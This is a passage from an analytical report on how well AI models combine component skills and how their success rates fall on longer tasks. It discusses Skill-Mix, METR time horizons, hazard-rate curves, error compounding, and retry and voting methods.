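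They then assumed that skills and topics occur independently of one another. Under that assumption, the expected number of pieces that match a random combination is at most

p_s^k × p_t × L,

where p_s is the average frequency of a skill, p_t is the average frequency of a topic and L is the number of sentences. For four skills, this comes to almost five matching pieces per combination, so success with four skills proves nothing. For five skills it is 0.07, and for six it is 0.001. The existing text could therefore cover at most about 7% of five-skill combinations and 0.1% of six-skill ones.

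With common skills removed, GPT-4 earned full marks on 12% of five-skill combinations and 8% of six-skill ones. Even if it had copied every matching text that existed, at least two fifths of its five-skill successes and nearly all of its six-skill successes would have been new combinations. Scoring the best of three texts is acceptable here because one success shows that the model can write the combination.

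The five-skill result is fragile. OpenAI has not disclosed what GPT-4 was trained on, and a larger collection would contain more matches. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) puts the limit at 11% for a collection of two trillion tokens, almost equal to GPT-4's 12%. The limit also depends on text length. Yu and colleagues measured frequencies in three-sentence pieces, but an answer with five skills can have four sentences. If frequencies rise in proportion to length, the limit for RedPajama alone rises from 7% to 38%.

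The six-skill result has a larger margin for error, since the same correction for length raises its limit from 0.1% to about 3.5%, still below 8%. Dependence between skills is harder to allow for because Yu and colleagues checked independence only for pairs. The limit would reach 8% if each additional skill were 2.4 times as common in texts that already showed the earlier ones as in texts overall. Related skills, such as different kinds of fallacy, could easily be that dependent, but texts combining them would tend to repeat the same few combinations instead of covering many new ones.

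The number of successes was also small. About a third of random six-skill combinations contain none of the 17 common skills. If Yu and colleagues filtered their original 100 combinations, about 33 would remain, and 8% of those is two or three successes.

A lenient grader could produce that many by mistake. Suppose that 80% of GPT-4's best texts really showed five of the six skills, and that the grader wrongly credited the missing one 10% of the time. Those mistakes alone would give a score of 8%. The graders did disagree. On five-skill combinations, before any skills were removed, GPT-4 scored 36% when it graded itself and 63% when LLaMA-2 70B graded it. LLaMA-2 also favoured texts from its own model family, and it sometimes counted a merely complicated question as an example of the fallacy called "complex question".

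Using human graders would not necessarily make the scores more reliable. When five language researchers graded five of GPT-4's texts, they differed from one another about as much as GPT-4's grades differed from their average. The researchers were stricter than the models about whether a text made sense. A text can earn the points for its skills by cramming them in awkwardly, and sometimes texts earned a point just by naming a skill. Refusing credit for naming a skill cut GPT-4's six-skill score from 29% to 19%.

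Even a sound counting argument would show only that the combination is new. A model might still put a remembered metaphor next to a remembered syllogism and change the nouns to fit the topic. The argument would still be useful to a forecaster because it would show that models can succeed on combinations absent from their training, but it can't be used to predict how often they will.

### A theory of why unseen combinations might work

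*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, by Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal, partly inspired Skill-Mix. It starts from the fact that larger models predict text better, and derives from this that they become competent at combinations of skills. It models language as a random graph, with texts on one side, skills on the other, and a line from each text to every skill a reader needs to understand it. In a classic example, city councilmen refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. To see that "they" means the councilmen, a reader has to resolve a pronoun, follow a causal explanation and know something about demonstrations.

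The theory's central assumption about language is that each text uses k skills chosen at random from the full list. Here k is the number of skills in an ordinary text, not the number in a test prompt. The theory doesn't require knowing what the skills are or how a text combines them.

The next part concerns the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word. Some loss is unavoidable, because a writer could continue most sentences in several ways. For one family of models, researchers found that the loss follows

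loss = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.61 represents the unavoidable part, and the other two terms are the excess loss. Increasing both N and D tenfold cuts the excess roughly in half.

To connect loss to understanding, Arora and Goyal imagine that each text comes with multiple-choice questions, such as "Who feared violence?" They assume that the model's average loss on these questions closely tracks its excess loss on ordinary text. They count a text as misunderstood if the loss on its questions is one half or more. If the average loss on the questions is δ, the share of misunderstood texts, θ, is at most 2δ.

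The misunderstood texts could all involve the same few skills, which would leave the model incompetent at those. Random links between texts and skills limit how far this can go. For the errors to be concentrated, a share q of all the lines from misunderstood texts would have to lead to some small share α of the skills. No such concentration is possible in a large random graph if

k θ D(q‖α) > H(θ),

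where

D(q‖α) = q log(q/α) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − α))

H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ).

H(θ) measures the number of ways to choose the misunderstood texts. The left side measures how unlikely it is that any one choice has its lines concentrated on the α share of skills. If the condition holds, this improbability outweighs the number of choices. Suppose each text uses eight skills and the model misunderstands 10% of texts. The condition then guarantees that, for at least 80% of skills, the model misunderstands at most about 31% of the texts that use them. If each text uses sixteen skills, the figure falls to 24%, because texts that use more skills spread the errors more evenly.

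To extend the result to sets of m skills, Arora and Goyal join the texts at random into groups of m. A group contains an error if any of its texts does, so the share of groups with an error is at most m times the share of texts with an error. Adding up the components' error rates in the same way gives the floor on composite accuracy when errors aren't assumed to be independent. Each group uses mk random skills, which can be treated as k random sets of m. If the excess loss falls to 1/m of its earlier value, the model has the same guarantee for sets of m skills as it previously had for single skills.

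Since a tenfold increase in scale halves the excess loss, the guarantee extends to pairs of skills after one such increase, sets of four after two, and sets of eight after three. If a language has 10,000 skills and a model becomes competent at single skills with 10 billion training tokens, the model would be competent in most sets of eight with 10 trillion tokens. There are more than 10^27 possible sets of eight, so the training text could include only a tiny fraction of them.

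Arora and Goyal's results depend almost entirely on the assumptions that skills are drawn at random and that loss tracks errors on the questions. Real texts are more specialised than a random draw implies, since recipes and court rulings use different skills. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of texts, but then they can't say how quickly the loss falls in each. No one can measure excess loss from text alone, because that requires knowing how predictable the text would be to people.

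The theory also uses a weaker notion of combining skills than Skill-Mix does. The skills in a set can come from different texts in a group, so a model may count as competent at the set just by understanding several unrelated texts. The theory applies only to reading texts like those in the training data, whereas Skill-Mix asks a model to write.

Most of the evidence on the assumptions is indirect. Within the LLaMA-2 family, larger models did better on Skill-Mix, as the theory suggests, but the number of skills they could combine did not double as predicted. LLaMA-2 70B, with ten times as many parameters as the 7B model, scored 0% with four skills, while the smaller model scored 5% with two. This isn't a fair refutation, because both models had the same training data and the test involved writing. The theory also predicts that models learn common skills sooner. Removing common skills from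 the test lowered GPT-4's scores for five and six skills, but slightly raised its scores for two to four.

Other papers have developed the mathematics. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (2024) compares predictions with simulations on random graphs of 20,000 skills and texts. It finds that they differ when each text uses few skills, because the model then does not learn skills independently. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) uses a different rule, under which a model can combine two skills if a path of learned links connects them. Neither approach can show whether the skills in real text are combined at random.

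### Training on pairs and triples

Models can get better at combining skills without getting larger. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 write texts with one, two or three Skill-Mix skills, then fine-tuned two small models, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B, on the 13,957 texts that earned full marks. The texts with two and three skills used only literary and rhetorical skills. The researchers then tested the models on combining skills from other categories, such as logic and common-sense physics, which had appeared only one at a time in the fine-tuning texts.

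The table shows the results on these held-out skills, in per cent. The score for one skill comes first, and each pair of figures after it gives the product baseline and then the observed score.

| Model and fine-tuning | 1 skill | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B, none | 46 | 21 / 28 | 10 / 4 | 4 / 1 | 2 / 0 |
| LLaMA-2 13B, single skills | 87 | 76 / 43 | 66 / 5 | 57 / 1 | 50 / 0 |
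| LLaMA-2 13B, one to three skills | 96 | 92 / 78 | 88 / 37 | 85 / 9 | 82 / 2 |
| Mistral 7B, none | 85 | 72 / 48 | 61 / 8 | 52 / 1 | 44 / 1 |
| Mistral 7B, single skills | 97 | 94 / 64 | 91 / 20 | 89 / 5 | 86 / 4 |
| Mistral 7B, one to three skills | 97 | 94 / 86 | 91 / 49 | 89 / 26 | 86 / 13 |

Training LLaMA-2 on single skills nearly doubled its score on one skill but raised its score on three only from 4% to 5%. Applying the product rule to the improved single-skill score would have given a forecast of 66% for three skills. The two fine-tuned versions of Mistral scored the same on single skills, but the one also trained on combinations scored more than twice as high on three skills and five times as high on four.

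Part of the shortfall comes from the pass@3 scoring, which favours single skills. If LLaMA-2's attempts were independent, its 96% success rate on one skill would imply a 66% success rate per attempt, and the best of three attempts at four skills would succeed 46% of the time rather than 85% (0.96⁴). The observed 9% is still far lower. The length limit also gets tighter as k rises, from one sentence for one skill to three sentences for four.

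Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general "meta-skill" for combining skills, since they improved on larger sets of skills than they had practised and on skills they had never practised together. This goes beyond Arora and Goyal's theory, in which a model can't combine more skills than its training texts do. The models may instead have learned only to write the compressed, slightly odd text that earns full marks. The evidence for five skills is also thin, since LLaMA-2 reached only 2%, which would be two successes in 100.

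GPT-4 both wrote the training texts and graded the results, so its grades could have favoured models that imitated it. Zhao and colleagues checked this by regrading LLaMA-2's texts for all skills with Claude 3 Opus. Claude gave higher scores, but these also rose after fine-tuning. For combinations of four skills, the score rose from 8% to 26% under Claude and from 1% to 15% under GPT-4.

Training was also more efficient with texts that combined more skills. A set of 8,000 texts with up to three skills each raised LLaMA-2's score on combinations of four skills to 11%, while about 10,000 texts with no more than two skills each left it at 1%. *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (2026) reports a similar benefit on WildBench, a test based on real user requests, where scores rose sharply when training moved from single skills to pairs.

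### Skills learned separately

Zhao and colleagues trained one network on all the skills together. An agent that learns skills over time may instead store each one separately and load several for a single task. Researchers have studied this with soft prompts, short blocks of numbers placed in a model's input where words would normally go. Training adjusts these numbers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

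Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, found that soft prompts learned separately for different skills could work together. They treated each prompt as a new word in the model's vocabulary and trained it on tasks that mixed the new skill with familiar ones. On digit strings, a small model combined two new skills much better with these prompts than with up to 200 worked examples. They also taught a 3-billion-parameter model two Skill-Mix skills, modus ponens and statistical syllogism, and it could often show both in one text without having been trained on them together.

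Training on combinations helped here too. When a soft prompt for turning odd digits into 0 and even digits into 1 was trained alone, it worked with an operation absent from its training 36% of the time. That rose to 85% when its training included combinations of up to three operations.

*When Skills Fail to Compose*, from November 2026, tested more pairs and scored each order separately. It used six operations on digits and six ways of editing a record that contains a name and a total. The table shows mean accuracy when a model applied both skills in one call and when it used a separate call for each.

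| Model | Digits, one call | Digits, two calls | Records, one call | Records, two calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 6.4% | 100.0% | 7.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.3% | 99.9% | 1.1% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9% | 88.2% | 2.0% | 99.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2.7% | 100.0% | – | – |

For every model, accuracy on each of the 27 ordered pairs of digit skills was significantly below the product baseline. The 88.2% for the largest Qwen model includes one set of skills in which an operation had not trained properly. Without that set, two calls succeeded 98.1% of the time.

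Averaging over skill order partly explains the difference from the earlier result. When the November study repeated the neologism test, the same two skills succeeded about 13% of the time in one order and between 44% and 90% in the other. The digit skills had a median accuracy of 100% when combined with operations that had been present during their training. The model could therefore carry out two operations in one call, but two separately learned ones usually interfered with each other.

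Small changes in layout could disable a skill. Leaving a gap of 20 empty positions between a soft prompt and the digits reduced the prompt's success rate below 20% in 63 of 66 cases. Training the skills to tolerate random material in that gap made them more robust, but pairs still failed. On the smallest model, every skill then had perfect accuracy alone, but the median accuracy of a pair was 0.3%.

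Replacing one skill with an equally good version could also break a working pair. The study retrained skills alongside particular partners until the pairs reached 98.0% accuracy on one model and 95.3% on another. It then swapped each partner for an independently learned version of the same operation. Every replacement scored at least 90% alone, but accuracy on the pairs fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. Standalone accuracy can't predict this drop, since it was high for both versions.

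Repairing a failed pair of skills could make a model worse at the edited skill on its own. After training on eight examples of the pair, median accuracy on that skill alone fell to between 1% and 23%, depending on the model. Also training on the original task kept it at about 89% or higher. A larger repair on one small model raised accuracy to 90.4% on the pairs used in training, but only from 5.7% to 10.4% on pairs with a new first skill.

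These results show that a model can score high on each component and still fail the composite almost completely, but they are a poor guide to how often that happens in ordinary use. Each soft prompt learns one skill in isolation and can become fitted to quirks of the exact position and context in which it was trained, whereas a language model normally learns its skills together, in the same weights, from text that mixes them. The tasks were also artificial, and the models had at most 7 billion parameters and could not write out their reasoning. In the comparison with two calls, the two-call method also gets more computation and a written intermediate result.

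Part of the study suggests that written instructions combine better than soft prompts. In this part, the 7-billion-parameter model received the record edits as short documents with a procedure and worked examples. When the two edits affected different fields, a single call scored within ten points of two calls on 16 of 18 pairs, whereas the soft prompts interfered with each other on all 18. But the documents still interfered on the six pairs where the order of the edits mattered.

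### Recent results on stronger models

Agents now often load written skills of this kind, but combining them can still hurt performance. *SkillFusion* (2026) tested several ways of merging skill documents for agents. On SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks, placing the documents one after another gave worse results than using none. Resolving the conflicts between them first gave better results than the best single document, even when that document was chosen in hindsight. On SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, picking the best single document for the job worked best.

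Skill-Mix scores for the newest models are hard to find. The closest recent comparison is *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026), which tested eight commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on long tasks whose steps require different skills. All eight were less accurate, by 4 to 10%, when they used the skills within the full task than when they were given steps in isolation. Accuracy fell most on planning. The largest models lost only a few points.

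These figures are for individual skills, so they correspond to in-composite accuracy and not to success on the whole task.

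## Failure rates on long tasks

The product rule requires a list of steps, which most long tasks don't have. A programmer who spends a day tracking down a bug in an unfamiliar system, for example, can't say beforehand how many steps must succeed. A forecaster can still apply a version of the rule by assuming that longer tasks contain more steps and using the time a skilled person needs for the task as a proxy for the number of steps.

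### Human time in place of a step count

The best-known measurements of this kind come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

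METR pays engineers to attempt each task and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs the agent on every task, usually six times, and fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, α reflects the agent's ability, and β is how much the log odds of success drop each time the task doubles in length. The 50% horizon is the t at which p is 0.5, and the 80% horizon is the t at which p is 0.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

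Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had been doubling about every seven months. On a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. By then the best models were completing most of the tasks, which made their horizons hard to estimate precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added harder tasks. On those with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

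The time a task takes people is only a rough measure of how many chances an AI has to fail at it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. They found that tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. If every minute of human work carried the same risk, a 30-minute task would be much harder than a 2-minute one. Their finding also means that raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

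The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid average and used an expert's figure instead. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is more trustworthy than any one model's horizon. However, stronger engineers may have attempted the harder tasks, a bias that the check could not test and that might still change the trend.

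A horizon measured on one kind of work may not hold for another. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and many jobs have neither. The November report also included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's results with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to estimate the METR horizons from a different index of AI ability, which may explain part of the gap.

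METR also doesn't count a batch of unrelated jobs as one long task. By its definition, solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems in a row is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its long tasks are more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. METR's data therefore exclude batches of unrelated jobs, for which the product rule's assumption of independence is most plausible.

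### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a very simple model fits METR's original data fairly well. Suppose a job consists of steps that each take a person d minutes, and that an agent gets each step right with probability s, independently of the others. A job of t minutes has t/d steps, so the product rule gives

S(t) = s^(t/d),

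where S(t) is the chance of completing the job. Let h be the length at which this chance is one half. Then s^(h/d) = 1/2, and substituting for s gives

S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

The formula no longer depends on the size of a step, so a forecaster can treat an hour's work as one task or as six ten-minute tasks, as long as failing any part fails the whole. Ord calls h the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay. The hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next minute given success so far, is constant. For an agent with a one-hour half-life, it is about 1.15% per minute.

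Such an agent completes 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks, because doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 50% chance of completing Tuesday's, it has a 25% chance of completing both.

Rearranging the formula gives the longest task that the agent can complete with probability p:

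t_p = h × log₂(1/p).

The 80% horizon is about a third of the half-life, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about 1/69. With a one-hour half-life, the agent would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 52 seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon instead of a third. Ord considered this difference small given the noise in the data.

Ord did not run a formal statistical comparison, but his exponential curves matched the results about as well as METR's own curves overall, with one parameter per model instead of two. The people METR had timed did not fit the pattern, though. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks. At a constant hazard rate, they would have completed about 6% of the 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. People may be better at correcting their mistakes, or the figures may pool people of different ability, with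 the stronger ones accounting for most of the successes on long tasks.

### Hazard rates that decline

Ord gave up the constant hazard rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. Reliability engineers often use this curve for parts whose risk of failure changes with age. Written in terms of the 50% horizon h, it is

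S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

The extra parameter k, called the shape, makes the hazard rate proportional to t^(k−1). The rate is constant if k is 1, rises with length if k is above 1 and declines if k is below 1. The estimates of k convinced Ord because they were significantly below 1 for every AI model. Most were near 0.6, and they changed little as models improved. The estimate for people was about 0.37. A better fit alone would not have been enough evidence, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the same curve without it.

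The table shows the chance of success for four shapes, all with a one-hour horizon.

| Length of task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | k = 0.7 | k = 0.6 (typical AI model) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 87% | 84% | 74% |
| 30 minutes | 71% | 65% | 63% | 58% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 32% | 35% | 41% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 16% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 5% | 9% | 22% |

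With a shape of 0.7, the agent completes 16% of four-hour tasks, well over twice what a constant hazard rate predicts. But it also fails 13% of six-minute tasks, compared with 7% under the constant rate. A forecaster who assumes a constant rate will therefore underestimate the agent's success on tasks longer than the horizon and overestimate it on shorter ones.

The error from assuming a constant failure rate is largest at high reliability. If the 50% horizon is one hour, the 99% horizon is 52 seconds under a constant rate, about 8 seconds with a shape of 0.7 and 3 seconds with a shape of 0.6. If the 50% horizon is 27 hours, the 99% horizon is about 23 minutes under a constant rate and about a minute and a half with a shape of 0.6. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and the shape stays the same, the 99% horizon would reach today's 50% horizon in 22 months under a constant rate and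 in about three years with a shape of 0.6.

None of these figures is well supported, because the data can't establish which curve to use. In Hamilton's analysis, METR's logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull curve, but the Weibull curve gave a 99% horizon one twentieth as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because its mechanism seems more plausible, and calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could badly distort the result.

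### Why the rate might fall or rise

METR's data record whether a run succeeded, but not when a failed run went wrong. The hazard rate in these models comes from comparing short tasks with different, longer ones, so it can appear to decline even if no agent becomes more reliable as it works.

A mix of easy and hard tasks is enough to make the overall hazard rate decline with task length. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of all tasks and four hours on the other half. It completes 45% of one-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. Extrapolation from the 45% at a constant hazard rate would predict 4% at four hours. The hazard rate is constant for each kind of task, but nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind.

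METR's own results suggest that this kind of mixing is common. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every run, six runs would all have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

METR's curve can itself arise from such a mixture. If each task has a constant hazard rate, and those rates follow an exponential distribution across tasks, the average success rate is exactly

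S(t) = 1 / (1 + t/h).

This is the logistic curve in which doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. It would give Claude 3.7 Sonnet odds of 59 to 15 on a 15-minute task, or a nearly 80% chance of success, which matches METR's estimate. A good fit therefore can't show whether agents become less likely to fail as a run goes on or whether the longer tasks just vary in difficulty.

Recovering from mistakes would lower the failure rate within a run. An agent that reads an error message or reruns a failed test can undo a mistake, as the late crews did in the Halden simulator, and a longer task may give it more time to do so.

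Misunderstood instructions also concentrate failures at the start. Suppose an agent misreads the instructions for 20% of tasks, whatever their length, and otherwise has a constant hazard rate. If its 50% horizon is one hour, it completes 12% of four-hour tasks, about twice what a constant hazard rate alone would predict. It completes at most 80% of even the shortest tasks, so it has no 90% horizon. On short tasks, fixing the misreadings would help far more than slowing the later failures.

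There are also reasons to expect the rate to rise. A language model's earlier output becomes part of its input, so mistakes can make further mistakes more likely, an effect known as self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models histories that contained errors. Liu and colleagues report in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* that the errors impaired later reasoning, but less so when the models reasoned before answering. Inherited mistakes had a similar effect on coding agents, which did worse with each further bug when they built on their own fixes.

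Both effects can occur at once, and the fitted shape shows only their net result. To separate them, an evaluator would have to find the first serious error in each run, or restart agents from a correct halfway point and see whether they do better than when they reach that point on their own.

### Do errors doom long outputs?

In 2023, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, applied the same arithmetic to every token a language model writes. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the range of acceptable ones, independently of the rest. An answer of n tokens is then acceptable with probability

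(1 − e)^n.

With an average of one fatal error per 1,000 tokens, 37% of 1,000-token answers would be acceptable, but only about 0.005% of 10,000-token answers. LeCun concluded that models that write one token after another cannot become reliable over long outputs without a major redesign.

The arithmetic is correct, so the replies concern its assumptions. One reply is that risk does not accumulate evenly over tokens. Most sentences can continue in many acceptable ways, and whether an answer is right may depend on a few decisions. In that case, a longer answer is riskier only if it contains more of these decisions. If an answer contains five and the model gets each right 98% of the time, it succeeds about 90% of the time, whether the answer is 200 tokens long or 2,000.

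A second reply is that models can correct themselves. LeCun's formula treats the first error as final, but a model that writes out its reasoning may notice a wrong line and replace it. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of introducing an error, and each step after an error has a 20% chance of repairing it. The chance that the work is correct then levels off at about 95% (0.20/0.21), however long the task gets. The formula gives 37% after 100 steps and almost zero after 1,000.

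Even with recovery on this scale, the chance of success still falls exponentially if one error in 20 can't be repaired, such as deleting the only copy of a file. It takes about 1,400 steps to halve, instead of 69. For a long enough task, the rate of irreparable errors matters more than the total error rate.

The error rate also falls as models improve. If the hazard rate is constant within a task, it halves each time the horizon doubles, which is every 3.6 months. LeCun's formula can therefore be roughly right for each model without setting a fixed limit on the length of task that later models can complete. METR's results support the weaker claim that any given model succeeds less often on longer tasks. They count against the stronger claim that every token carries the same permanent risk, because the estimated hazard rates decline with task length.

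### Retries, checks and saved work

The simplest way to make up for a low success rate is to retry the whole task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 37% of 100-step tasks, and seven independent attempts give it a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. On 1,000-step tasks, it would need about 69,000 attempts for the same chance. Retrying therefore becomes impractical as tasks get longer, even if a perfect test can identify a successful attempt.

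Much of that work is wasted, because a run that fails at the last step loses the results of all the earlier steps. In the earlier example from Liu and colleagues, a model has two attempts at problems it solves half the time, and keeping correct answers from separate attempts raises the success rate from 44% to 56%. The advantage grows with the number of parts, but keeping the correct answers requires a way to recognise them.

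MAKER, a method from Meyerson and colleagues (2025), does this by voting. It breaks a task into very small steps, samples several answers to each and accepts the first answer that gets k votes ahead of the others. If a model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, the right answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

At 90% accuracy and k = 5, voting gives the wrong answer about once in 59,000 steps, so 98% of 1,000-step tasks finish without an error. Raising k to 8 cuts the error rate to one in 43 million, so about 98% of million-step tasks do. The average number of samples per step rises only from about 6 to 10. Meyerson and colleagues used the method to solve a Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which discs move between pegs one at a time, making more than a million moves without an error.

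Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well because a fixed rule determines every move, so the puzzle divides into steps that each have one right answer. Voting also works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any other. If a wrong answer is the most common at some step, adding more votes makes the error more likely.

Liu and colleagues analyse a more general procedure, in which the system checks each new result, keeps the first one that passes and otherwise tries again from the last saved result. Let ρ be the highest chance, at any step, that the check rejects an attempt, and let α be the highest chance that a result it accepts is wrong. If the system allows R attempts per step, it completes all N steps correctly with probability at least

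[(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^N.

This is still a product over the steps, but each factor now depends on the check as well as the model. More attempts bring the first part, 1 − ρ^R, close to 1, but they don't change the second part, because the system keeps any wrong result that passes the check and moves on to the next step.

In their example, a task has 100 steps, the check rejects half of all attempts, and 0.02% of the results it accepts are wrong. With up to 12 attempts per step, the system completes the task correctly at least 95.6% of the time and needs fewer than 200 attempts on average. If 1% of accepted results were wrong, no number of retries could raise the guarantee above 37%. Guaranteeing 95% success requires an error rate among accepted results below about 0.05% for 100 steps and 0.005% for 1,000. These guarantees assume the worst case, in which nothing later repairs a wrong result, so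 a system that can catch its earlier mistakes may do better.

A stricter check lowers α but rejects more correct results. Suppose a correct result passes a single check 90% of the time and a wrong one passes 30% of the time. Requiring a result to pass seven independent checks would let through only about one wrong result in 4,600, but it would reject more than half of the correct ones. Accepting a majority verdict avoids many of those rejections on long tasks, though it takes more checks to reach the same precision. Both calculations assume that the checks err independently. Seven checks by the same model may make the same mistakes, in which case repeating them adds little.

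Checking an intermediate answer doesn't verify the reasoning that led to it, so a system that passes its full reasoning to the next step may also pass along unnoticed mistakes. Self-conditioning does harm in this situation. Passing only the checked answer avoids this but can leave out an assumption that a later step needs.

Retries also help less when the same tasks keep failing. On one set of 50 multiplication problems in base 7, a 14-billion-parameter model was right on 14% of first attempts. If every problem had a 14% chance of being solved on each attempt, 32 attempts would solve 99% of them, but the model solved 84%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved 36.8% of pairs of competition-style mathematics problems within eight attempts and 38.4% within 128. It may have failed some of the remaining pairs because its replies hit the token limit.

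GPT-5's results on METR's tasks suggest a similar ceiling. Suppose an agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on a third and succeeds half the time on the rest. Its average success rate on one attempt is 50%. If it had a 50% chance on every task, independent retries would raise that rate to 75% with two attempts and 97% with five. Instead, two attempts give 58%, five give 66%, and no number of attempts gives more than 67%. A forecaster who knows only the average success rate at a given task length can't tell these two cases apart, but running each task several times would show the difference.

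## Why composite abilities can appear suddenly

A composite score can stay near zero through several model releases and then rise steeply, even while the component skills improve steadily. On a ten-step task, increasing per-step accuracy from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the product baseline from 11% to 35%, and increasing it to 0.99 raises the baseline to 90%. Researchers often call such a jump emergence.

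In the next table, each new model makes half as many errors per step as the one before.

| Model | Accuracy per step | Ten steps | Fifty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 10.7% | 0.001% |
| Second | 90% | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Third | 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% |
| Fourth | 97.5% | 77.6% | 28.2% |
| Fifth | 98.75% | 88.2% | 53.3% |

Someone who ran only the fifty-step task, 100 times per model, would probably see no successes from the first two models and about eight from the third.

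How sudden the jump looks depends partly on the scale of the graph. When per-step accuracy p rises slightly, accuracy on n steps rises by n × p^(n−1) times as much. On a ten-step task, raising per-step accuracy from 50% to 51% adds about 0.02 percentage points to composite accuracy, while raising it from 95% to 96% adds about 6.6. But the first increase is larger in proportion, at 22% compared with 11%, and on a logarithmic scale, which shows proportional changes, the curve has no sudden rise.

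### The weakest component

Adding Δ to component i's accuracy p_i multiplies the product by 1 + Δ/p_i, so the same number of points gives the largest proportional gain on the weakest component. Suppose the fuel assistant reads tables correctly 95% of the time and converts units correctly 90% of the time, but writes only 20% of formulas correctly. It completes about 17% of jobs. Ten more points on formulas would raise that to 26%, while ten more on conversion would raise it only to 19%. The weakest component isn't always the best one to work on, because its accuracy may be much harder to raise.

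A weak component can also delay improvement on the composite task. The assistant can't complete more than 20% of jobs until its formulas improve, however good its other skills become. If it then learns formulas quickly, the composite score rises quickly too.

### Image generators that learned colour last

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) saw composite abilities appear suddenly during training. They trained diffusion models, which produce images by gradually removing noise, to draw circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training images covered four of the eight combinations: a large red circle and the three combinations that differ from it in one property. The small blue triangle was the hardest test because it differs from every training image in at least two properties.

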